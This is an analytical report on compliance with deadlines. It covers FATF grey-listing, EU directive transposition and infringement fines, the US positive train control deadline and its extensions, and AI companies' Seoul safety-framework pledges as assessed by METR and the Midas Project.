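*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank study, estimates that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A comparison of flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, probably because foreign banks that have closed accounts have little reason to reopen them. This lasting loss gives countries a good reason to avoid being listed, but it weakens the reward for getting off the list.

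Other researchers doubt that listing has any general effect. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argued that international banks had moved money out of listed countries, and estimated that cross-border bank lending fell by around 15 percent. Because of gaps in the data, her analysis covered only ten listed countries and 656 observations. A reanalysis with 2,680 observations found a fall of less than 3 percent, which could easily be chance, and no consistent harm to foreign direct investment, portfolio investment or World Bank aid. This is probably because banks consult many lists and also buy detailed information on individual customers, so they learn little from the grey list.

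Investors may also have begun to read a listing as a sign that reform was coming. Morris and colleagues found the clearest signs of harm between 2008 and 2015. From 2016, the grey list contained only countries that had agreed to a plan, and some indicators, such as stock market value, tended to improve after listing.

The average cost of a listing today is probably real but far smaller than 7.6 percent of GDP. Governments still change their behaviour as if it were large. Deterrence based on an overestimate is fragile, though, because a finance minister who concludes that previous listings cost little has less reason to hurry.

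### Paper compliance, politics and poor countries

Critics object that countries pass laws to satisfy the FATF and then don't apply them. Morse's main results are about laws, and Zerden regrets that Morse's book does not test whether laundering or terrorist financing actually declined. Morse does report fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks in countries with comprehensive laws, but cautions that these countries may also have been taking other measures. In response to the criticism, the FATF began rating results as well as laws in 2013, and its current round of reviews, which began in late 2025, gives results more weight. Pakistan's experience suggests that this can work, since it had to prosecute people as well as pass laws. However, a government can still arrange a few prominent convictions before an inspection.

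A second complaint is that listing decisions are political. In 2021 India's foreign minister said his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Politics may also have protected Pakistan from the blacklist, because the FATF works by consensus and China, Turkey and Malaysia reportedly opposed blacklisting it. But Morse counted at least 18 official US allies on the grey list, and the numerical thresholds limit how far members can choose their targets. The thresholds only determine who enters the review, though, and members still judge whether a country has made enough progress, which leaves room for favouritism.

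The hardest objection to answer is that listing harms poor countries. Morse describes Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once operated and only one remains, though other banking rules contributed. Vanuatu and Nauru temporarily lost all their banking links. The website Just Security reports that donors, including the World Bank, often treat a whole listed country as high-risk and delay or stop payments. A country without trained investigators and bank supervisors can't get off the list quickly, however much the listing harms it.

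The FATF changed its criteria in October 2024, partly for this reason. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, up from $5 billion. Countries on the United Nations list of least developed countries enter the review only if the FATF sees a significant risk, and then get up to two years to improve instead of one. The FATF expected the changes to roughly halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed.

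That is a sensible way to separate countries that can't comply from those that won't before listing any of them, but it does little for countries already on the list. The FATF had listed Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen under the old criteria, and all three were still on the list in June 2026. Haiti's progress report had been postponed, so the FATF's published account of it might be out of date, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

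## Statistical evidence: late European Union directives and studies of many treaties

Each treaty has only a few late parties, so it is hard to separate the effect of a response to a missed deadline from the circumstances of one country. The European Union (EU) offers a much larger sample because it gives its member states thousands of obligations with deadlines and counts the deadlines they miss.

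A directive is an EU law that sets an aim and a deadline, and each of the 27 member states must then write the aim into its own law, a step called transposition. By the end of November 2025, the deadlines had passed for 1,022 directives on the single market, the EU's common trading area. Counted separately for each state, that is about 27,600 deadlines. The European Commission, which checks that states apply EU law, counted 316 cases in which a state had still not reported complete national measures. Some of these directives concern safety, transport or the environment, and others concern matters such as taxation and company accounts.

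### From a letter to a fine

A late state goes through a fixed series of steps, described in the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*:

1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, which asks the government to explain itself, usually within two months.
2. If the answer does not satisfy it, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion. This sets out why the state is in breach and formally asks it to comply, usually within another two months.
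3. If the state still does not comply, the Commission may refer the case to the Court of Justice. Most cases end before this point.
4. If the Court finds a breach, the state must put it right. If it doesn't, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a fine.

Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, Article 260(3) has allowed the Commission to ask for a fine the first time it takes a state to court for failing to notify its national measures. Amalfitano (2020), in *Commission v Romania and Commission v Ireland*, describes the purpose as stronger deterrence. The provision does not cover a state that has notified a complete but incorrect law, or one that does not enforce its law.

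The Commission can send its first letter soon after a deadline passes, but the later steps are slower. Cullen International's *Transposition status of key EU environmental directives* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission wrote to 19 states about a consumer law that had been due two months earlier. In December 2025, the average case over missing notifications had lasted 15.2 months without reaching the Court, against a target of 12.

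Belgium was the first country to pay under the shortcut. It had until January 2016 to transpose a directive on building high-speed broadband networks. The Commission sent its reasoned opinion that September and then extended the reply period from two months to five, according to Ganado Advocates' *The Obligation of Member States to notify measures transposing directives*. Belgium was still not ready, so the Commission asked the Court for €54,639.36 a day, starting on the day of the judgment. It gets such figures by multiplying four numbers:

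daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × country factor

The flat rate was then €680. The Commission chose 9 for seriousness, on a scale from 1 to 20. Duration adds 0.1 for each month of delay, so 18 months gave 1.8. The country factor, which reflects ability to pay, was 4.96 for Belgium.

€680 × 9 × 1.8 × 4.96 = €54,639.36

Belgium passed most of the missing law while the case was pending, leaving gaps only in the Brussels region. The Commission cut the seriousness figure from 9 to 1, reducing its request to €6,071.04. In July 2019 the Court set the penalty at €5,000 a day, or about $5,600, Courthouse News reported. A further year of delay would have cost Belgium about €1.8 million, a very small sum for a national government.

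The ruling mattered more for its legal reasoning. The Court had taken almost ten years to apply Article 260(3), and EIPA's *Sharpening the Teeth of the Infringement Procedure* (2020) stresses that the Court applied the article to partial notification as well as to a complete failure to notify. Otherwise a state could have escaped penalties by notifying one minor measure.

Because the Belgian penalty started only with the judgment, Belgium paid nothing for the three and a half years before it. A government facing only that kind of penalty could transpose the directive just before the ruling and owe nothing. A lump sum for past delay removes that option. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, when Romania was late with a directive on money laundering, the Commission asked for €6,016.80 for every day between the deadline and compliance. Romania was 754 days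 late, which came to about €4.5 million, and in 2020 the Court ordered it to pay €3 million. In the waiver model, a lump sum makes the penalty S grow with each day of delay.

The Commission had already made a similar change for states that ignored a first judgment. *Old Dog Learns New Tricks* explains that when such a state finally complied, the Commission no longer withdrew the case but asked for a lump sum.

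### Did ranking or fines reduce the backlog?

Since November 1997 the Commission has also published a scoreboard that ranks the member states. Its main figure is the transposition deficit, the share of directives past their deadline that a state has not fully notified. The averages up to 2012 come from the Commission's *Internal Market Scoreboard No 26* (2013), and the 2014 figure comes from its *Transposition* (2015).

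| Date | Average share overdue | Context |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 6.3% | First scoreboard |
| November 1998 | 3.9% | |
| May 2002 | 1.8% | A year after leaders set a 1.5% target |
| November 2004 | 3.6% | Ten countries had joined in May |
| May 2008 | 1.0% | |
| November 2009 | 0.7% | Last count before Article 260(3) |
| November 2011 | 1.2% | |
| November 2012 | 0.6% | |
| Late 2014 | 0.5% | Record low |
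| December 2022 | 1.1% | |
| December 2024 | 0.8% | |
| December 2025 | 1.1% | |

The new fines cannot explain most of the fall, because about 97 percent of it came before they existed. The average deficit also did not drop below its 2014 low after Belgium became the first state to pay one in 2019. But the older fines for ignoring a judgment were available throughout, and nobody knows how high the deficit would have gone in the 2020s without the new ones. The Commission mainly credits targets and peer pressure, and says only that Article 260(3) "may also have had an impact".

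The case for ranking states rests mainly on timing, since the deficit fell by more than a third in the scoreboard's first year. Over the same period, the share of directives that at least one state had not applied fell from 26.7 to 14.9 percent, according to European Sources Online's *Single Market programme* (1998). Linton reported that in the first table Austria had the highest share of directives overdue, at 10 percent, followed by Germany at 8.5 percent, while Denmark had the lowest, at 3.2 percent.

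But the heads of government had also promised in June 1997 to transpose single market law faster, and Austria, a member for less than three years, was still catching up. There was also no comparable set of unranked laws to serve as a control. Something clearly prompted governments to act in 1997, but the figures can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the promise. The European Parliament's *Report on the Internal Market Scoreboard* agreed that publication helped, but called for an examination of why states were late.

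Targets have a mixed record. Governments took more than five years to meet the 1.5 percent target that their leaders set in 2001. They met the next target, 1 percent by 2009, a year early, according to the European Commission. The Commission proposed a target of 0.5 percent in 2011. The average had fallen to that level by late 2014 but was back at 0.7 percent six months later.

The percentages also depend on the number of EU single market directives, which fell from 1,420 in 2012 to 1,022 in 2025. Over that time the deficit nearly doubled, from 0.6 to 1.1 percent, but the number of missing notifications rose by about 31 percent, from 241 to 316.

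More seriously, the deficit makes governments look punctual when they are not, because most of the 1,022 directives are years old and nearly every state transposed them long ago. For the seven directives that fell due in the previous three months, September to November 2025, the deficit was 61.9 percent, meaning that states had missed the deadline in well over half of cases. Cullen International reports that only six states had fully transposed a directive on energy efficiency by June 2026, eight months after its deadline.

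Delays have not become much shorter either. Directives still outstanding in December 2025 were 9.7 months late on average, compared with almost ten months in 2012. These averages exclude late directives that states had since transposed. Ranking and legal action seem to have persuaded governments to transpose directives, but not on time. The waiver model predicts roughly this result when a penalty is unlikely in the first year and a state can still avoid it by complying before the case reaches court.

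Publicly naming late governments probably has little effect in those early months too, because so many are late together. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists 19 states that missed a January 2026 deadline for a financial disclosure law. The EU can also postpone a deadline for everyone, as it did for duties in its AI Act.

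### Incapacity or unwillingness

National wealth does not explain which countries are late. In December 2025 Spain had 27 directives overdue, while Slovakia, which is poorer, had five. In November 2012 Romania, one of the poorest members, had a deficit of only 0.4 percent, while Belgium had the highest, at 2.0 percent.

Italy is a good example of how much depends on political attention. Between May and November 2012, during a debt crisis, it cut its backlog by 21 directives and its transposition deficit from 2.4 to 0.8 percent, so it could evidently have done this earlier. Its prime minister was Mario Monti, who as EU commissioner for the single market had launched the scoreboard and called the 1997 backlog "intolerable".

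Other delays have administrative causes. In Belgium the regions share lawmaking power, so one slow region can keep the whole country in breach, as Brussels did over broadband. The Commission advises governments to start planning before the EU adopts a directive, which suggests that many start late.

Academic studies find both causes. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) analysed several thousand breaches of EU law. Small countries with efficient civil services had the best records, which fits the management approach. Politically powerful countries broke the rules most often. This fits the enforcement approach, since a powerful state can better withstand pressure.

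In *Complying with Europe*, Falkner, Treib and colleagues (2005) followed six labour-law directives through fifteen member states and found that the usual cause of delay differed by country. Governments in the Nordic members normally put the duty to comply ahead of objections at home. In Germany and Britain, among others, compliance depended heavily on whether the government of the day liked the directive. In a third group, which included France and Greece, officials often did nothing until the Commission put pressure on them. A fine might persuade governments in the second group to comply, while an early letter from the Commission may be enough for the third.

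In addition to the late directives, the Commission estimates that states have transposed another 1.1 percent incorrectly. Nine countries, including Germany, France and Italy, do badly on both lateness and accuracy. Pressing a government to meet a deadline could make its transposition less accurate. Neither measure shows whether anyone inspects the factories or buildings that the law covers.

### Studies across many treaties

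Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues tried to measure results directly in a 2022 synthesis of research on whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The studies measured very different things, such as trade, pollution and torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

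Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. An estimated effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z of 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.5, and the same effect would give a Z of 4. A Z-statistic therefore measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance rather than how large it is.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but that those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable intended effects. Some may have done harm; child labour, for example, tended to rise after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties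 for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them.

The team also compared four treaty features: transparency rules, oversight bodies, complaint procedures and enforcement. They defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four associated with better results, while trade and finance treaties worked with or without it.

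This looks like strong support for the enforcement approach, but it rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers:

| Type of treaty | Number studied | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the comparison is between two environmental treaties and 31 others, 28 of which deal with other subjects. Anything else that made those two treaties work better, such as a cheap technical solution, would look like an effect of enforcement. More studies of the same two treaties can't solve this problem.

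The team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before they saw the results, so they did not pick the finding out of many afterwards. However, their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defined enforcement more broadly than the final study did, counting "naming and shaming" as well as fines. The final study therefore provides less evidence about naming than planned, and it does not test public lists that banks and investors act on, such as the FATF's.

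Studying more treaties would not remove the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, because governments may accept strong penalties only where they already expect to comply. Political scientists had debated this problem using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule were more likely to follow it. Von Stein replied in 2005 that most of them would have done so anyway. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins answered that a treaty can both attract governments that are willing to comply and constrain what they do afterward, and that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

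EU directives largely avoid this problem because a directive normally binds every member, including governments that voted against it. But the findings may not apply to countries without a common court, or to companies making voluntary pledges.

Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects in measurements taken soon after countries signed than in later ones. Poirier thinks the attention and contacts during negotiation may change behaviour more than the law does afterwards. Governments may also sign when they are already changing course, and the treaty may add little. Either explanation is discouraging for deadlines that fall years after signing.

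*Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* (Foster and Voigt, 2024) gives a more hopeful account of non-compliance procedures, which mostly carry no penalties. It concludes that they are often quicker and cheaper than international courts and can step in before harm occurs. Its evidence comes from legal case studies, so it can't show that countries would have done worse without the procedures. But the statistical finding that oversight bodies make no difference also has a weakness, because it compares what treaty texts provide rather than what the bodies did. Kyoto's facilitative branch existed on paper for years before it first wrote to Canada, while the Montreal committee took up Russia's case four months before the deadline.

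## US railways and the positive train control deadline

In 2008 the US Congress gave the country's main railways until 31 December 2015 to install positive train control (PTC), which brakes a train automatically when the driver fails to. Nearly all missed the deadline, and the last finished in December 2020, five years late. The late railways were run by companies and public transit agencies rather than national governments, and they could threaten to stop services that people needed.

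### What Congress required

A PTC computer in the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite or from transponders in the track. It receives signals and speed limits by radio from equipment beside the line and from the railway's control office. If the train approaches a red signal and the driver doesn't slow down, the computer gives a warning and then stops the train. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018) defines PTC as a system designed to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. PTC does not protect people walking on the tracks, who account for most rail deaths, or cars at crossings.

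The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, had been recommending technology like positive train control (PTC) since 1969. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The commuter train's driver had been texting. President George W. Bush signed the law requiring PTC less than five weeks later.

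Congress had been working on a law before the crash. The House of Representatives had voted for a 2014 deadline with possible two-year extensions, and the Senate for a narrower requirement due in 2018, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015). The final law set the deadline at the end of 2015 and gave the agency, which regulates rail safety, no power to extend it.

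The requirement covered passenger lines and busy freight lines that carried chemicals poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine. It applied to 41 railways and about 58,000 of the network's 140,000 route miles, at an estimated cost of more than $14 billion, according to Ronald Batory, then head of the Federal Railroad Administration, in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (2018).

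### Why nearly every railway was late

GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed 29 railways for *Positive Train Control* (2015). Only five expected to have PTC running on their own tracks by the deadline. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date.

Much of the delay came from the technology. PTC had more than 20 main components, many of them new, and only two or three suppliers made some of the most important ones. Railways also run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives have to work with another's equipment. The largest freight railways were all installing the same system. They had expected its central server in 2014, but it was still in testing in September 2015. Four of the five railways that expected to meet the deadline had chosen other systems.

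PTC also needs radio spectrum, and some licence holders refused to sell or lease theirs, or asked for terms the railways thought unfair. In April 2015, more than half of commuter railways still lacked the spectrum they needed.

Antennas caused another delay. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015) blamed the Federal Communications Commission, which stopped antenna construction for over a year while it worked out how to review their effects on historic sites and tribal land. But GAO adds that freight railways had already put up about 10,000 poles without the legally required review, so the railways were partly responsible.

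Cost was mainly a problem for commuter and small freight railways. Five of the 13 commuter railways in the survey said they were short of money and that repairs to things like bridges came first. Congress had authorised $50 million a year for five years to help with PTC and similar technology, but provided the money in only one of those years. None of the big freight companies named funding as an obstacle.

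By mid-2015 the seven largest freight railways had at least partly equipped just over half of their locomotives and installed about half of the trackside units. They expected to have 39 percent of their locomotives fully equipped by the end of the year. Twenty-nine percent of commuter railways aimed to finish installing equipment by then, and their trade association expected all commuter railways to have PTC running by 2020. Of the smaller freight railways GAO interviewed, one expected to be ready on its own track.

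Almost every railway missed the deadline, so it was probably infeasible for most of them. Some still seem to have fallen further behind than others because they started late. By July 2015, BNSF had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives, Canadian National 12 of 1,546, and Kansas City Southern none of 614. Metrolink, whose train had crashed at Chatsworth, had equipped all 109.

Congress had reason to expect the delays. The regulator warned it in 2012 that railways might be late, and in 2013 GAO found that only one of the four major freight railways it reviewed expected to meet the deadline.

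### The threat to stop service

The regulator said it would enforce the deadline from 1 January 2016. Its guidelines allowed a fine of up to $25,000 a day for each section of track that a railway wilfully failed to finish. A railway with 100 unfinished sections could in theory have owed $2.5 million a day.

The railways warned that they would stop running some trains instead. In *Union Pacific Update on Positive Train Control*, a notice to customers, Butler (2015) wrote that Union Pacific would refuse toxic chemicals from 30 November and suspend passenger trains by the end of December. The law required PTC only on lines carrying these two kinds of traffic, so halting them was also a way to comply. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, said it would suspend its national network by mid-December.

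The consequences could have been serious. Water utilities said they might run short of the chemicals that make drinking water safe. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group with an interest in the outcome, forecast $30 billion in economic losses and 700,000 lost jobs, according to Roll Call's *Railroad Shutoff Threats Complicate Train Technology Deadline* (2015). Freight railways normally have a legal duty to carry what customers send, but the head of the federal board that oversees that duty told senators it "is not absolute" (Fortune, 2015).

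The railways' threat to stop trains was probably at least partly genuine. Agri-Pulse reported that the chief executive of BNSF said he had "serious questions" about running trains in knowing violation of federal law. Railways feared losing insurance cover and facing much larger lawsuits after a crash. But stopping trains would have cost them revenue, and nobody found out how long they would have continued.

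The regulator's acting head, Sarah Feinberg, refused to suggest a new date to Congress. Since 2014 her department had been asking Congress for the power to grant extensions case by case, but Congress had not acted. A fatal Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015 had made a long delay harder to defend, and a leading Democratic senator withdrew his support for a five-year extension. Leaders in both chambers settled on three years. The extension became law on 29 October, three days after Union Pacific's notice.

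### What the 2015 law demanded in return

Congress extended the deadline to 31 December 2018 for all railways, without requiring them to show that they had tried to meet the original one. The EU later postponed its dates for high-risk AI in a similar way.

The railways had to submit a new plan within 90 days. It had to state how much equipment they would have installed and how many employees they would have trained by the end of each year, and when they would obtain any radio spectrum they still lacked. They also had to report their progress every year, and the regulator had to publish the reports. The regulator could fine a railway for missing the yearly totals in its plan, without waiting for the 2018 deadline. But the law barred the regulator from approving or rejecting the new plans, so the railways largely set their own milestones.

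A railway could get up to two more years if it met six criteria, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation* explains:

- It had installed all its PTC hardware by the end of 2018.
- It had acquired all the spectrum it needed by the same date.
- It had trained the staff who worked where PTC was running or in testing.
- It had PTC in operation or in trials on regular trains. Amtrak and the large freight railways needed this on most of their required network, and other railways on at least one part of it, unless the regulator accepted a substitute.
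- Its plan included a schedule for finishing as soon as practicable, and by 31 December 2020 at the latest.
- It had certified in writing that it would comply by the date in that schedule.

The regulator had 90 days to decide on a railway's extension request and had to approve it if the railway met the criteria. The law allowed no extension beyond 2020. Mine-clearance extensions, by contrast, depend on a decision by other governments, and a country can ask for them repeatedly.

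### Fines, money and progress

Seventeen railways missed at least one of the hardware milestones they had set for 2016, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroads’ Progress Toward Implementation of Positive Train Control Systems* (2018). The regulator wrote to all of them but fined only seven, all of which were no more than a third of the way to completion. It fined seven other railways for late progress reports, and all 14 paid. For 2017, it was stricter and proposed the maximum fine of $27,904 for each of the 13 railways that missed hardware or spectrum milestones.

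That fine was too small to change a railway's plans. At 3 percent interest, delaying $1 million of spending for a year saves $30,000, already more than the fine. In the formula D < p × S, the regulator had raised p to about 1 for a missed milestone, but S was still very small.

Losing the two-year extension was a much bigger threat. A railway without all its hardware in place at the end of 2018 would have broken the law. It could have faced daily fines, and it would have run the same risk of lawsuits that the companies had complained about in 2015.

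The government also helped the railways. Between 2008 and September 2018, it provided about $1.16 billion in grants and $1.35 billion in loans, nearly 20 percent of the estimated cost, and much of this money went to passenger railways. Officials met with all 41 railways in early 2018, pressed suppliers to deliver faster, and wrote to the governors of states whose commuter lines were behind.

The railways' own progress reports supplied the figures below. METRO Magazine gives the one for December 2017, and the others come from the regulator.

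| Date | Hardware installed | Freight route miles with PTC running | Passenger route miles with PTC running |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 60% | | |
| Early 2017 | 77% | 18% | 24% |
| December 2017 | | 56% | |
| March 2018 | 93% | 60% | 25% |
| June 2018 | 97% | 66% | 24% |
| December 2020 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Passenger railways bought and installed a lot of equipment between early 2017 and mid-2018, but the share of their network with PTC running didn't rise. This matches the incentives under the extension criteria, since most of these railways could qualify with all their hardware installed but only one part of the network in trials. Hardware has to come first anyway, so the order of work might have been similar without the criteria.

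At the end of 2018, PTC was running on 71 percent of required route miles, but only four railways, including Metrolink, had finished. GAO reports that the regulator eventually gave extensions to 36 others. Most railways that asked for more time wanted the full two years. The remaining railway, in New Mexico, had a temporary exemption and a plan to finish by 2020.

The railways used nearly all the time they had. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2019), no more railways had finished by March 2019, and nearly all the unfinished railways planned to finish in the last quarter of 2020. Most of the remaining work was getting different companies' systems to operate together. GAO warned in *Positive Train Control* (2020) that several railways still faced tight schedules in April 2020. On 29 December, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced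 that PTC was running on all 57,536 required route miles.

### Deaths during the delay

The NTSB counted 145 accidents between 1969 and 2015 that PTC would have prevented. These accidents killed about 300 people, or six to seven a year. In testimony reposted by Metroforensics (2018), the NTSB counted 22 such accidents and 29 deaths from the 2008 law to September 2018.

The extension did not cause all 29 deaths. Eight people died in the Philadelphia derailment, when an Amtrak train entered a curve at more than 100 miles an hour. PTC would have slowed the train, but the crash happened seven months before the original deadline, so it could have happened even if the railway had been on schedule.

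The derailment at DuPont, Washington, on 18 December 2017 is a clearer example. An Amtrak train crashed on a new route that was not yet using PTC, killing three people, according to KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) calls the deaths preventable but lists several contributing factors. The crash happened almost two years after the original deadline, and under the 2008 law the line should have had PTC before it carried passengers.

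At the 2008 to 2018 rate of about three deaths a year, a five-year delay would lead to around 15 deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because PTC was already running on much of the network by 2018 and a few rare crashes account for most of the deaths. Even fewer deaths can be attributed to Congress's leniency, since no response could have had PTC working everywhere on 1 January 2016. If a tougher response had brought completion forward by one year, it might have saved up to three lives.

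### Did Congress give in?

The final terms suggest that it did. In July 2015 the Senate passed a version that let the transportation secretary approve or reject each railway's dates, with 2018 as the limit. The October law removed that approval power and allowed some railways until 2020. No railway paid anything for missing the 2015 date, and Kansas City Southern got the same three years as railways that were almost ready. Some railways had warned in GAO's survey that a blanket extension might let others delay.

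Congress's 2008 law had no extension clause, so by October 2015 Congress could either move the deadline or risk a halt in chlorine deliveries. If it had kept the House's original extension clause, the regulator could have judged railways one at a time, well before they were all late. The heavy daily fines didn't help, because the railways' response to them would have hurt the public.

The milestones probably worked better than their origins suggest. The strongest evidence is from 2018. That August, the regulator sent warning letters to nine railways that had installed less than 90 percent of their hardware by the end of June and might not qualify for an extension. Eight of them applied in December with evidence that they met the criteria, and the ninth was the New Mexico railway with the exemption. The eight had known about the PTC duty for ten years, but they finished installing their hardware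 in the last months before they would have lost the extension.

But the railways had told GAO in 2015, before the new law, that they would be one to five years late, and they finished five years late. Several said that moving the date would not change their schedules. The law may therefore have done little to speed up the work as a whole. It more likely kept the schedule from slipping further. Caltrain, a commuter railway near San Francisco, had expected to be ready on its own tracks in 2015 but was one of the nine at-risk railways in 2018.

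The railways met the 2018 deadline only loosely, since 37 of the 41 needed more time, but the 2020 deadline held. In February 2019 Jennifer Homendy, a member of the NTSB, told CNN (2019) that "there should be no more extensions on PTC", and Congress didn't grant any. By then the large freight companies had PTC running on most of their required lines and needed the extra time mainly to make it work with other railways' trains, so they had much less reason to threaten another shutdown. The railways that were still far behind were mostly commuter lines, which could not have stopped the country's chlorine shipments.

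## AI companies' dated pledges to governments: Seoul and the White House accord

AI companies have twice accepted fixed dates for safety work with no law or regulator to enforce them, whereas the American railways had both. They made the first promise in Seoul in May 2024, and by the deadline of 10 February 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had at least a draft to show. The second, the White House accord of September 2026, has deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

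### The Seoul promise

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the UK government announced on its first day that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the big American developers and companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris. The full text, kept in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, also lists what the companies agreed to do and explain:

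- Set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them.
- Describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds.
- State what they would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy it at all.
- Assign responsibility inside the company and let outsiders see whether it was following its own framework.

A fixed-date deadline was therefore supposed to create a set of triggered ones, one for each threshold.

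The text allowed the companies to change their approach if they gave public reasons, and to withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments covered only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. They included no penalty for missing the Paris date and no procedure for dealing with a company that missed it.

The signatories also had some reason to expect governments to be patient. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four large developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024 three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that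 the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Who published a framework

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checks each published framework for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for halting development. The last column below shows how many of the nine METR found.

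| Original signatories | Framework by 10 February 2025? | Elements found, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | 8 |
| Naver | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | Yes | 4 |
| xAI | Draft only, final text in August 2025 | 6 |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No, and none by December 2025 | – |

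Ten of the sixteen companies had at least a draft framework by the deadline, a better record than that of the Paris climate pledges, which were due on the same day and which almost every country filed late. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed in Seoul, so they had promised something they had already done. Of the other thirteen companies, seven produced at least a draft in time. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the last week or so before the deadline, which suggests that the approaching summit pushed some companies to finish.

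The six companies that published nothing have a poor excuse if they claim they were unable to. A framework is perhaps ten or twenty pages long, and Naver and Cohere, which are far smaller than Google, both published one. Inflection AI has the best case, because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. IBM or Samsung could argue that the rule was unclear because they had no model advanced enough to count as frontier. That defence would not be very strong, since they had promised to publish a framework whether or not they had such a model yet. Mistral can't easily use this defence because it competes with the leading developers.

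### A document is not the same as its contents

The deadline required companies to publish a framework, and a thin one was enough to meet it. Cohere published one, but METR notes that it emphasises risks in particular areas of use over catastrophic ones. The harms it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Some are serious, but most are not what the governments meant by severe risks from frontier models. METR found no conditions in the framework for halting development or deployment, although Cohere had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not make the model safe enough.

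Only six of the original sixteen companies, those in the table's first row, have a framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development. METR's count is generous in that it treats an element as present however weak it is. The count also includes updates up to December 2025, so some frameworks may have been weaker on the day they were due.

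Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies, graded the sixteen companies. It judged that ten of them, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled the whole promise. Six of the ten got an F, probably the six with no framework. If so, the other four had published something but fell short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

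Meta therefore has all nine of METR's elements and a failing verdict from the Midas Project. The two assessments are compatible because METR checked whether a framework contained a threshold, while the Midas Project judged the threshold's quality. The Midas Project complained that thresholds were vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Under Microsoft's framework, for example, a model poses a high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert trying to build a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Thresholds were supposed to be checkable under the Seoul text, but two honest evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful.

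Neither assessor is neutral. METR first proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and the Midas Project exists to criticise AI companies. But anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, so the finding that six had not depends little on who made it.

### What the host governments did

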